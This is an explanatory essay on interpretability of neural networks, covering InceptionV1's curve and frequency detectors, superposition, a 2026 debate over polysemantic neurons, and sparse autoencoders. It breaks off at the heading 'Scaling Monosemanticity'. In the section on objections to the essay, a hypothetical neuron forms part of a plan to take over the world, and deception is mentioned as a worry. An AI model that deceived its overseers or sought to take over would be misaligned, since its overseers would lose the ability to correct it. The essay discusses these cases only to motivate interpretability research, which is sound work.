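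The seventh argument concerns whether the explanation is good enough to build from. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set every weight of a curve-detecting network by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. They compared the two sets of detectors on drawn curves and reported that the artificial ones approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, describes the hand-written units as mostly recovering the original performance when put into the network. Neither statement gives a number, and the hand-written detectors did not match the originals' tolerance of colour and texture. The hand-written detectors show that the method the researchers read from the weights can detect curves, which a plausible account of the weights could fail to do. They don't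 show that InceptionV1 uses no other method.

### What the seven arguments leave open

Olah and colleagues concluded that curves activate these units, that each unit responds to a different orientation, and that any other cause of activation must be rare or weak. The evidence supports this modest conclusion well because the tests have different weaknesses. For example, if a visualisation were misleading, that would not explain why the weights also form the shape of a curve.

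None of the seven arguments shows how much the network's final answer depends on these units, so they don't settle the dispute over texture. They also don't establish that the unit is the right thing to study. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) trained a dictionary made of small groups of directions and found that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from a single curve manifold, a continuous shape in activation space on which different positions represent different curves. On this account, the ten detectors are more like ten marks on a dial than ten separate features. Neighbouring units would take over from one another as a curve turns under either description, so the tuning experiments can't decide between them.

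### A feature nobody predicted

Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals, and most people would expect a vision system to have them. Researchers might therefore be finding only what they already know how to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) answers this worry with fifteen units in layer 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness changes across an image, so it is high in fine detail and low in a blur.

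Many of the photographs that activate these units show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, so the units respond to boundaries within objects as well as at their edges. The researchers also drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, and varied the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen units covered all 360 degrees.

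Judging by the weights, 3a probably builds these units by taking earlier detectors for fine and smooth texture at any angle and placing them on opposite sides. The strongest connections to each unit come from two clusters of earlier units, one for high frequencies and one for low, and the clusters are the same for all the high-low detectors. The weights fit this explanation better than the alternative that 3a combines earlier detectors for changes in texture at particular angles.

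To check this, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simpler patterns. For a weight from earlier unit a at position p, the approximation is

W(a, p) ≈ h_a s_H(p) + l_a s_L(p)

The non-negative numbers h_a and l_a measure how much each earlier unit belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. The numbers s_H(p) and s_L(p) describe where each group excites or inhibits the later unit. These two spatial patterns are nearly opposite in sign, so one group generally excites the later unit where the other inhibits it. The researchers then tested the groups on drawn textures with a single frequency. Each group's response depended on the frequency and hardly at all on the angle, as the explanation requires.

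One earlier unit looked like an exception because it already detected a contrast between textures. If the network used it that way, its weights to one of the high-low detectors should have formed a positive stripe down the middle, but they matched the pattern for high-frequency texture. The bottleneck in InceptionV1 may have made the division into two groups unusually neat, but the researchers found similar groups in networks without a bottleneck.

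The researchers listed the 20 units in the next layer with the largest weights from the high-low detectors. Eight of them help to detect boundaries. One of these, a detector for vertical boundaries, responds to a vertical change in frequency whichever side has the detail. A change from sharp to blurred is evidence that one object has ended, which could explain why the network learned this odd feature.

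### A dog's head from either side

The circuits for curves and frequencies are near the start of the network. Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit through four layers, ending in units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The network has learned to detect left-facing and right-facing heads separately, although it could have used a cruder method and looked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Over three layers, the two pathways contain mirrored units that inhibit each other, and units in the circuit's last layer respond to heads facing either way. The researchers call this pattern unioning over cases.

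A simplified version shows what the mutual inhibition does. Let L and R be the evidence for a head facing left and a head facing right:

head = max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L)

The result is 1 if exactly one of L and R is 1, and 0 if both are 1. This is the logical operation XOR. The real circuit behaves only partly like this, and more direct connections also carry information about parts of heads to the final units.

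The positions of the weights fit this account. Units that detect a head together with a neck are excited by head detectors only on the side where the head should be. Where the left-facing and right-facing cases join, their areas of excitation extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of dogs facing either way can meet at the same point.

The evidence for the dog-head circuit is still weaker than for curves. A controlled series of dogs is much harder to draw than a series of arcs, although the researchers suggested using a 3D model. They also planned to edit the weights, but left this for a later article. Until someone does it, the circuit remains a good but untested interpretation of the weights.

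### Hand-picked examples, small weights and labour

The researchers chose which examples to write about. They say that thousands of hours studying individual units convinced them that most units are understandable, or that other directions are where units are not. The high-low detectors show that the method can find features people don't expect, but somebody still had to recognise a pattern in them before studying them, and the researchers gave many other units in the early layers only a few minutes of attention. To estimate how many units are understandable, researchers would have to choose units at random and run the same tests on them.

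The unexplained weights are harder to assess, because each may be small but hundreds of small inputs can add up to a large one. The best evidence that they matter little is that the hand-written detectors work on drawn curves without copying every small weight. But drawings have plain backgrounds. In a cluttered photograph, the small weights might keep the unit from responding to hair or grass, and the comparison on drawings could easily miss this.

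The most serious practical problem is the amount of work required. The researchers first expected the curve family to take a week, but after months of work they thought a complete study would fill a book. They responded to this concern by saying that much of the time went into techniques that are useful elsewhere, and that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. Visualisations and photographs for any unit take seconds to look up, and anyone who understands one curve circuit largely understands its rotated copies. But a first glance relies only on the visualisations and photographs, which the human studies found to be a poorer guide to a unit's moderate activations than to its extreme ones.

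Automation has since taken over some of the steps. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), which calls the work on InceptionV1 a promising template, extracts the circuit for a chosen feature by removing weights that the feature doesn't need. The 2025 study of vision transformers finds features that respond to a particular part of the image by calculating how much each feature's activation reveals about position and keeping those above a threshold. With the dictionary they trained in 2026, Fel and colleagues found groups of related directions without first sorting the units into families. These procedures shorten the search, but researchers still have to propose an explanation of each unit and design experiments to test it, which took most of the months spent on curves.

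## Why one neuron responds to several things

In 2017, researchers using the diversity term in feature visualisation found that unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (4e:55) responds to cat faces, cats' legs and cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron "isn't responding to some commonality of cars and cat faces", because its visualisations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Cammarata, one of the essay's six co-authors, changed his mind in October 2026. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this neuron and most others like it.

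The dispute matters because polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. Suppose a later neuron responded to both pets and garages, and 4e:55 had a weight of 0.8 to it. The weight might be positive because a cat's face is evidence of a pet, or because the front of a car is evidence of a garage. The network stores only one number, so a researcher can't divide it into a part for cats and a part for cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a chain of three such neurons has 125 possible readings. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network into pure features or to train networks that have no polysemantic neurons. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to unfold a network.

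### Storing more features than there are neurons

*Zoom In* tentatively suggested that a network spreads a feature across many neurons to fit in more features than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks do this by training very small ones on artificial data. Nobody has a list of the true features of an image network, but the researchers had created the features in this data themselves, so they could check where the network put each one.

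The toy network compresses n numbers, x, into m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each of the n numbers is the value of one feature, and m is smaller than n. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed layer. The dot product W_i·W_j measures interference, the amount by which feature j raises or lowers the reading for feature i. The network learns W along with a bias b for each feature.

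The researchers controlled two properties of the features. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent from an input, in which case its value is zero. If it is present, its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Importance, I_i, is how heavily an error in feature i counts in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features into five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU did the same no matter how rare the features were. With the ReLU, the network began keeping more than five features as they became rarer. It first arranged some of them in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and then in more complicated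 shapes as the features became rarer still. The results were similar with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

If five features have to share two dimensions and all five are always present, the network represents only the two most important. If they are rare enough, it can represent all five by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81.

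Suppose every feature has a bias of −0.31. The table shows each feature's reading before and after applying the bias and ReLU, first when only feature 1 is present and then when features 1 and 3 are both present. Each feature that is present has a value of 1.

| Feature | Only 1 present: before | After | 1 and 3 present: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
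| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the bias cancels its interference with its two neighbours and the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so only feature 1 is left. Its reading is 0.69 instead of 1, but longer vectors and a larger bias would correct that.

When features 1 and 3 are both present, each nearly cancels the other's reading, and both raise the reading for feature 2, which lies between them. The network therefore outputs feature 2 even though it is absent. Directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times direction 2, so the compressed layer holds the same two numbers as it would for a weak feature 2, and no method of reading the layer could distinguish the two cases. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network that receives "dog" and "heart"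 together and outputs "apple".

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present in half of all inputs, two or more are present 81% of the time. If each is present in 1% of inputs, two or more are present in about one input in a thousand, and only about 2% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. When features are this rare, the network can store all five and will seldom confuse them.

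The pentagon also shows how superposition would produce a neuron like 4e:55. Suppose the two compressed numbers are the activations of two neurons, and feature 1 points along the first. Feature 1 raises that neuron's activation by 1, and features 2 and 5 raise it by 0.31 each. The neuron then responds to three features that are unrelated but share the same two neurons.

### The phase change

Whether a network gains from superposition depends on how rare and how important its features are. The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other.

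The network could store only feature 1 and always guess the average value of feature 2, which is p/2. Its expected squared error would be

p/3 − p²/4

Or it could store both features in opposite directions, as the single number x₁ − x₂, and rebuild them as max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). This is perfect when only one feature is present. When both are present, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square is 1/6 on average. Both are present with probability p², so the total expected error is

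2 × p²/6 = p²/3

The second arrangement, superposition, has the smaller error when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, its error is 0.0033, compared with 0.0308 for ignoring feature 2. At p = 1, its error is four times as large as that of ignoring feature 2. If errors in feature 2 count only a tenth as much as errors in feature 1, the threshold falls to 0.16, because interference also adds error to the more important feature.

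Elhage and colleagues call the switch from one arrangement to another a phase change, like water freezing, and they drew a phase diagram showing the conditions for each arrangement. They think phase changes could explain why some neurons respond to one feature and others to several. They also showed that a toy network could compute the absolute value function on features in superposition, so a network can use features without unpacking them first. They therefore suggested that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one that has a neuron for every feature. But they said it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. The toy network's features are all independent, and its only task is to reproduce its input, whereas an image network can discard whatever doesn't help it classify images.

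### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers often treat the two terms as if they meant the same thing, which the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* sets out to correct. A layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that respond to several features. But the reverse doesn't follow. Consider two features and two neurons:

A = 0.7x₁ + 0.7x₂

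B = 0.7x₁ − 0.7x₂

Neurons A and B each respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But A + B depends only on x₁ and A − B only on x₂, so the features don't interfere. The layer has enough dimensions for both features, but it stores them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Finding those directions would separate the features, and wouldn't require a dictionary larger than the layer.

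A neuron can also respond to different things because later layers need to treat them alike. For example, the dog-head units in InceptionV1 respond to both left-facing and right-facing heads. In other cases, the different things may look alike in a way that researchers have missed, as baseball stitching and a shark's mouth do in the activation atlas.

There is direct evidence of superposition in real language models, but it concerns the vectors that represent tokens rather than neurons. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes research by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, who started from the Anthropic toy model and examined the output layers of four families of language models. These layers have a vector for each of tens of thousands of tokens, but only a few thousand dimensions. The models represented every token, so the vectors had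 to overlap, and the overlap shrank in proportion to 1/m as the width m grew.

Random directions would behave the same way, since the squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions is 1/m on average. With 4,000 dimensions, the typical dot product is about 0.016, far smaller than the 0.31 in the pentagon. But token vectors are directions in the residual stream, where single coordinates have no obvious reason to mean anything. This result therefore leaves open the possibility that neurons in the MLP layers, which have their own activation function, each respond to only one thing.

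### The V-shape reading of 4e:55

Cammarata, who now works at the AI start-up Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026. He writes that he had seen the grid of cat and car images for 4e:55 hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds considering what single thing they might all show. He decided it was a V, since a cat's face has a pointed outline and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

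The best evidence for this reading is that it explains responses that the old one doesn't. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes lower its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train activate it too. Storing "cat" and "car" in the same neuron to save space would not explain why it responds to a pool table.

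This is still much less testing than the curve detectors received. Researchers could draw plain Vs at different angles, without fur or metal, and measure the response. They could also read the weights to see whether earlier detectors for slanted lines excite the neuron in the right places. The V-shape explanation also has to account for the cats' legs and for the eyes and whiskers in the visualisations. Cammarata first wrote that this was not a cat and car neuron but a V-shape neuron. A revision on 30 October, which Head Topics describes, says that the neuron does detect cats and cars and that the V is the feature underlying both. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much of the response comes from the V rather than from details that only cats or only cars have.

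Observers also risk finding common features everywhere. The Alignment Forum post mentions neurons in image networks that respond to unrelated groups of pictures such as "poetry" and "dice". An observer looking for a link might say that both show small dark marks on a pale surface. That could be correct, but the description also fits a dalmatian or a sheet of music, so the observer would have to check whether those activate the neuron too.

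### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's general explanation for such neurons is that, as they develop, they start responding to related things, and then to things related to those. He calls this recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call it polysemantic.

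The newsletter thezvi quotes another of Cammarata's examples. A neuron in a frontier language model mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and saw that they contained "pr" words too. He also says that more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share, and that as far as he knows nobody had noticed them before.

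He lists five reasons why a neuron may appear to be polysemantic:

- the tools for studying it are too weak
- people have drawn poor explanations from those tools
- the network has learned badly, for example because of its architecture or training data
- the neuron has generalised recursively
- the network has put unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time, which is superposition

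He thinks the first four explain nearly all cases. Superposition and recursive generalisation lead to opposite predictions about which things will share a neuron. Under superposition, many groupings work almost equally well, so the one the network learns reveals very little, and a second training run would probably pair cats with something else. If recursive generalisation is the cause, the members of a group should resemble one another in some way that the network uses, and a second run should produce similar groups.

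Cammarata's strongest argument against superposition in image networks is an experiment. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable. If the original neurons were confusing because the network had too few of them, an equally large network should have had the same problem. He attributes the earlier result to the old architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the neurons look less interpretable than they were. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't the whole cause. But calling a neuron "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and the human studies of visualisation give good reason to test such judgements.

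### What the audits counted

For language models, the essay relies on what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. In Qwen3-32B, a large open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand another 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

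A neuron pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. The ReLU in InceptionV1 removes negative activations, but a neuron in a model such as Qwen3-32B can have either sign, and each sign may go with a different kind of text. It is therefore reasonable to count poles, but this gives a higher figure than counting neurons. A neuron that responds positively to contracts and negatively to recipes would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean, and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both ends.

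News reports set these results beside a much lower figure from 2023, when Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. The procedure had three steps:

1. **Explain:** GPT-4 read passages of text with the neuron's activation marked on each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate:** GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
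3. **Score:** the researchers compared the predicted activations with the real ones.

For only 5,203 of the model's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%, did the explanation account for more than half of the variance in activation. This is a demanding test. Suppose an invented neuron has activations of 8, 8, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on ten tokens. The two highest are on the word "diy" and the middle four are on other words about home repairs. If the explanation is "the word diy", a perfect simulation predicts 8, 8 and then eight zeros. The share of the variance that it explains is

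1 − Σ(real − predicted)² / Σ(real − mean)² = 1 − 64/89.6 = 0.29

The neuron fails the test, although anyone looking at the ten tokens would say it responds mainly to one thing. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that the explanation was too narrow, or that GPT-4 simulated the neuron badly.

Cammarata has since returned to the same model with newer AI tools. He found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

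| Audit | What it counted | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a short explanation accounts for over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job | about 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress, as thezvi also points out, because the model, what was counted and the test all changed. The two audits of GPT-2 XL both counted whole neurons, so they differ only in the test, but that is the most important difference. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so chance isn't the problem. A fairer comparison would score the new explanations for those 500 neurons by how well they predict activations. That would show how much of the improvement comes from better explanations and how much from an easier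 test.

The Qwen3-32B figures also depend on the thresholds used, according to Head Topics. The curve detector 3b:379 shows how thresholds can matter, since many of its weak activations came from images without a visible curve. It would seem to respond only to curves in an audit that ignored weak activations, but might not in one that included them. If superposition mostly affects weak activations, counting only the main features each neuron responds to could easily miss it.

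### Objections to the essay

People outside interpretability reacted most strongly to the essay. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested it may be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while one observer quoted by thezvi noticed that interpretability researchers were much calmer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

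Cammarata thinks researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. The network has grouped them because it treats them as similar, and he thinks the label "polysemantic" often reflects the observer more than the neuron. But the grouping helps someone reading a circuit only if the meanings can share one explanation of each weight. If every later neuron uses "diy" and "do it yourself" in the same way, the 25 connections reduce to one. If one later neuron handles spelling and another handles home repairs, the researcher again has to work out which meaning each weight is for, even if the group is a natural one.

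Nanda's other concern is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but can't easily guarantee that they haven't missed anything. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could check even the pairs one by one. Nanda also argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits, which a list of labels doesn't do.

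Cammarata argues that larger models are easier to understand because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise, and because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could mean, as in a jigsaw puzzle. This could make a wrong label easier to notice, since it would clash with the labels around it. He also suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that people worry about, such as deception, because those are built from many smaller pieces. Size doesn't guarantee a full explanation, though. In a model with a million neurons, leaving 2–4% of the poles unexplained would mean 40,000–80,000 poles, and these would be wherever the model does something people haven't thought of.

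*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article from MIT Technology Review, reports the views of two other critics. One of them, Chris Potts of Stanford University, said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata would partly agree that it is a hunch. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, promises a technical companion paper, and says his most ambitious claim, that studying neurons directly might be most of what the field needs, is highly speculative. He would disagree that it doesn't make the problems easier, because he thinks researchers can now start ordinary experiments on neurons and circuits without untangling the network first.

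Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because somebody could label nearly every neuron in a model and still understand very little of what it computes. A label such as "words that begin with pr" describes when a neuron is active, but not how the weights produce that response or what later layers do with it. Three of the seven arguments for the curve detectors were about those questions. Cammarata's more modest conclusion, that researchers should at least include a network's own neurons among the things they study, still holds.

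Some support for that conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about meanings. Arora and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers are as sparse a basis as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, so describing what the model does takes no more active neurons than active latents. This weakens one practical reason for training a sparse autoencoder, since the model already has neurons. The finding doesn't show whether each neuron has a single meaning, because a description can use few neurons and still include some that nobody understands.

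## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each of a layer's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a set that can be much larger than the number of units in the layer. If the layer stores its features in superposition, these directions may match the features. Researchers train the autoencoder on the activations of a trained network without changing the network's weights.

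Anthropic's researchers first tried to train language models without superposition, and they explain in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) why they gave this up. When they made activations so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that four equally common features each determine a different next token, and that the model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 for A and ⅓ for each of the other features, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the probability is ½ for every feature, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore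 produces the polysemantic neuron. The researchers concluded that they would have to extract the features after training.

### From recorded activations to labelled latents

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network over a large collection of text and record the activation vector x of one layer at many tokens. Bricken and colleagues used 40 million passages, took 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors.
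2. Pass each vector through an encoder, which computes an activation for every latent: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ).
3. Pass these activations through a decoder, which adds up the latents' directions: x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
4. Adjust the encoder vectors eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the biases bᵢ and c to reduce the loss.
5. Read passages that activate each latent to different degrees, and write a label for it. A language model can do this step too, as it did for the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

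The loss, averaged over the recorded vectors, is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty, the autoencoder could halve a latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving its activation and doubling the length of its direction. In 2023 the researchers prevented this by fixing every length at 1. The formula above comes from Anthropic's April 2024 training notes, which describe the new penalty as probably the most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

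The encoder and decoder have separate weights because they serve different purposes. Three latents in the 2023 dictionary responded to different parts of Base64 strings and had similar decoder directions, but their encoder vectors pointed further apart, which reduced confusion between them.

Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful algorithms for finding sparse sums of this kind, partly because those might recover features that the network can't use. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so the next part of the model can probably separate any features that the SAE can.

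### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units and the activation (2, 1). The dictionary contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.894, 0.447), which points along (2, 1). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two latents, with activations of 2 and 1, or from the third alone, with an activation of √5 = 2.24. The L1 penalty is 3 in the first case and 2.24 in the second, so it favours the single latent.

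An exact reconstruction doesn't give the lowest loss, however. With λ = 0.4 and a single latent of activation f, the loss is

(2.24 − f)² + 0.4f

which is smallest at f = 2.24 − 0.2 = 2.04. The rebuilt activation is (1.82, 0.91), slightly too short. This is called shrinkage. The reduction of 0.2 is the same whatever the strength of the feature, so one that should have an activation of 0.15 disappears. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, thought that shrinkage significantly harmed their own dictionaries.

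The example also shows how the penalty can produce misleading latents. Suppose (1, 0) stands for the word "the" and (0, 1) for a text about physics. If the two often occur together, a latent for "the" in physics texts lowers the penalty, even if the network represents the word and the subject separately. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. They accepted that the penalty might be responsible, and the loss can't be used to tell whether it is. But they thought the network probably does represent some of these combinations, because it can then predict the next word more sharply than by adding a prediction for "the" to one for physics.

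### Size, dead latents and measures of quality

The researcher chooses the number of latents in advance. The number ranged from 512, one per neuron, to 131,072 in the 2023 experiments. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better and contain rarer and more specific latents, but they need more compute and memory. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large needs about 20 billion weights.

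Some latents stop activating during training, so their weights do nothing. A latent counts as dead if it stays inactive over a large sample, such as 10 million tokens. In 2023 the researchers used a method they called resampling. At four points in training, they looked for dead latents and gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. By April 2024 they had stopped resampling because fewer than 1% of latents were dead without it, but dead latents returned a month later in the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet.

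Researchers use three main measures to judge the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Variance explained, which also scored the explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons, here compares the reconstruction with the real activations. For the third measure, researchers replace the layer's activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse it predicts text:

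loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal)

L_normal is the model's usual loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L_zero is its loss when those activations are all set to zero. For example, if these losses were 3.00, 3.21 and 4.00, the SAE would recover 79% of the difference between L_zero and L_normal.

Anthropic's April 2024 results show that changing the penalty improves some of these measures and worsens others. The figures are for dictionaries of 131,072 latents and the residual stream of a four-layer transformer.

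| λ | Latents active per token | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

With nine latents per token, a person can read the whole description of an activation, but the description leaves out more of what the model uses. The percentages in the last column also overstate how good the reconstructions are, because setting a whole layer to zero can hurt performance so much that even a mediocre reconstruction recovers most of the loss.

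These measures don't capture whether people can interpret the latents. Templeton and colleagues tried another penalty, based on the tanh function. It improved the measures but made the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries

The L1 penalty limits how many latents are active, as intended, but it also lowers the activations of those that remain active. Two common variants separate these effects.

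A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, without an L1 penalty. With k = 1, it can rebuild the input (2, 1) exactly, with an activation of about 2.24. Its disadvantage is that it uses the same number of latents for every input, simple or complex.

A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent a threshold θ. If z is the encoder's value before the ReLU, then

f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

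With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 2.24 is unchanged and a value of 0.3 becomes 0. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their activations, so a strong activation adds no more to the penalty than a weak one, and the number of active latents can differ between inputs. The count doesn't change smoothly, so training has to use an approximate gradient near the threshold.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, deal with dictionary size. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to two more specific latents in the next and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it means that a larger dictionary can lose a useful general latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder rebuilds each activation several times, using only the first m latents each time:

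L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

If m takes the values 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the first 1,000 latents must give a reasonable reconstruction on their own. This pushes them towards common, general features and leaves the details to later latents. A researcher still has to choose the group sizes.

### "Towards Monosemanticity"

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, the smallest language model that contains an MLP layer. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Lee Sharkey and others had begun similar work earlier. In parallel, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to another model in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

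The researchers chose a few latents whose meaning a program could check and tested them closely. One seemed to respond to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those with an activation above 5. Among the tokens with the weakest activations, only 25% were in Arabic script. The latent was also inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activated a different Arabic latent. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron whose activity was most similar to the latent's responded to a mixture of other languages.

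These tests show when the latent is active, but it could be tracking a pattern in the text that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested its effect on the output. When they removed the latent by replacing x with x − fᵢdᵢ, the model predicted Arabic script less well. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the latent at its highest observed value. The model then produced text that matched the label instead of continuing the list. These results are good evidence that the model uses the latent, because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on what the model did with them.

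To find out whether such latents were typical, one of the researchers scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, so a latent or neuron would score lower if it had a second meaning at weak activations. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. The sample contained only 162 latents and neurons, but the difference is very large. The sample excluded the 11% of latents that were dead or almost never active.

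As a further check, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a second dictionary on the activations of the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The more complex latents in the original dictionary therefore depend on what the transformer learned, and not just on the statistics of the text.

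Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 79% of the loss, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. Neel Nanda reported that the main results held up when he trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model. But more than half of his latents were extremely rare, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder vector, which he couldn't interpret. Counting latents therefore overstates how many features a dictionary has found.

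### "Scaling Monosemanticity"

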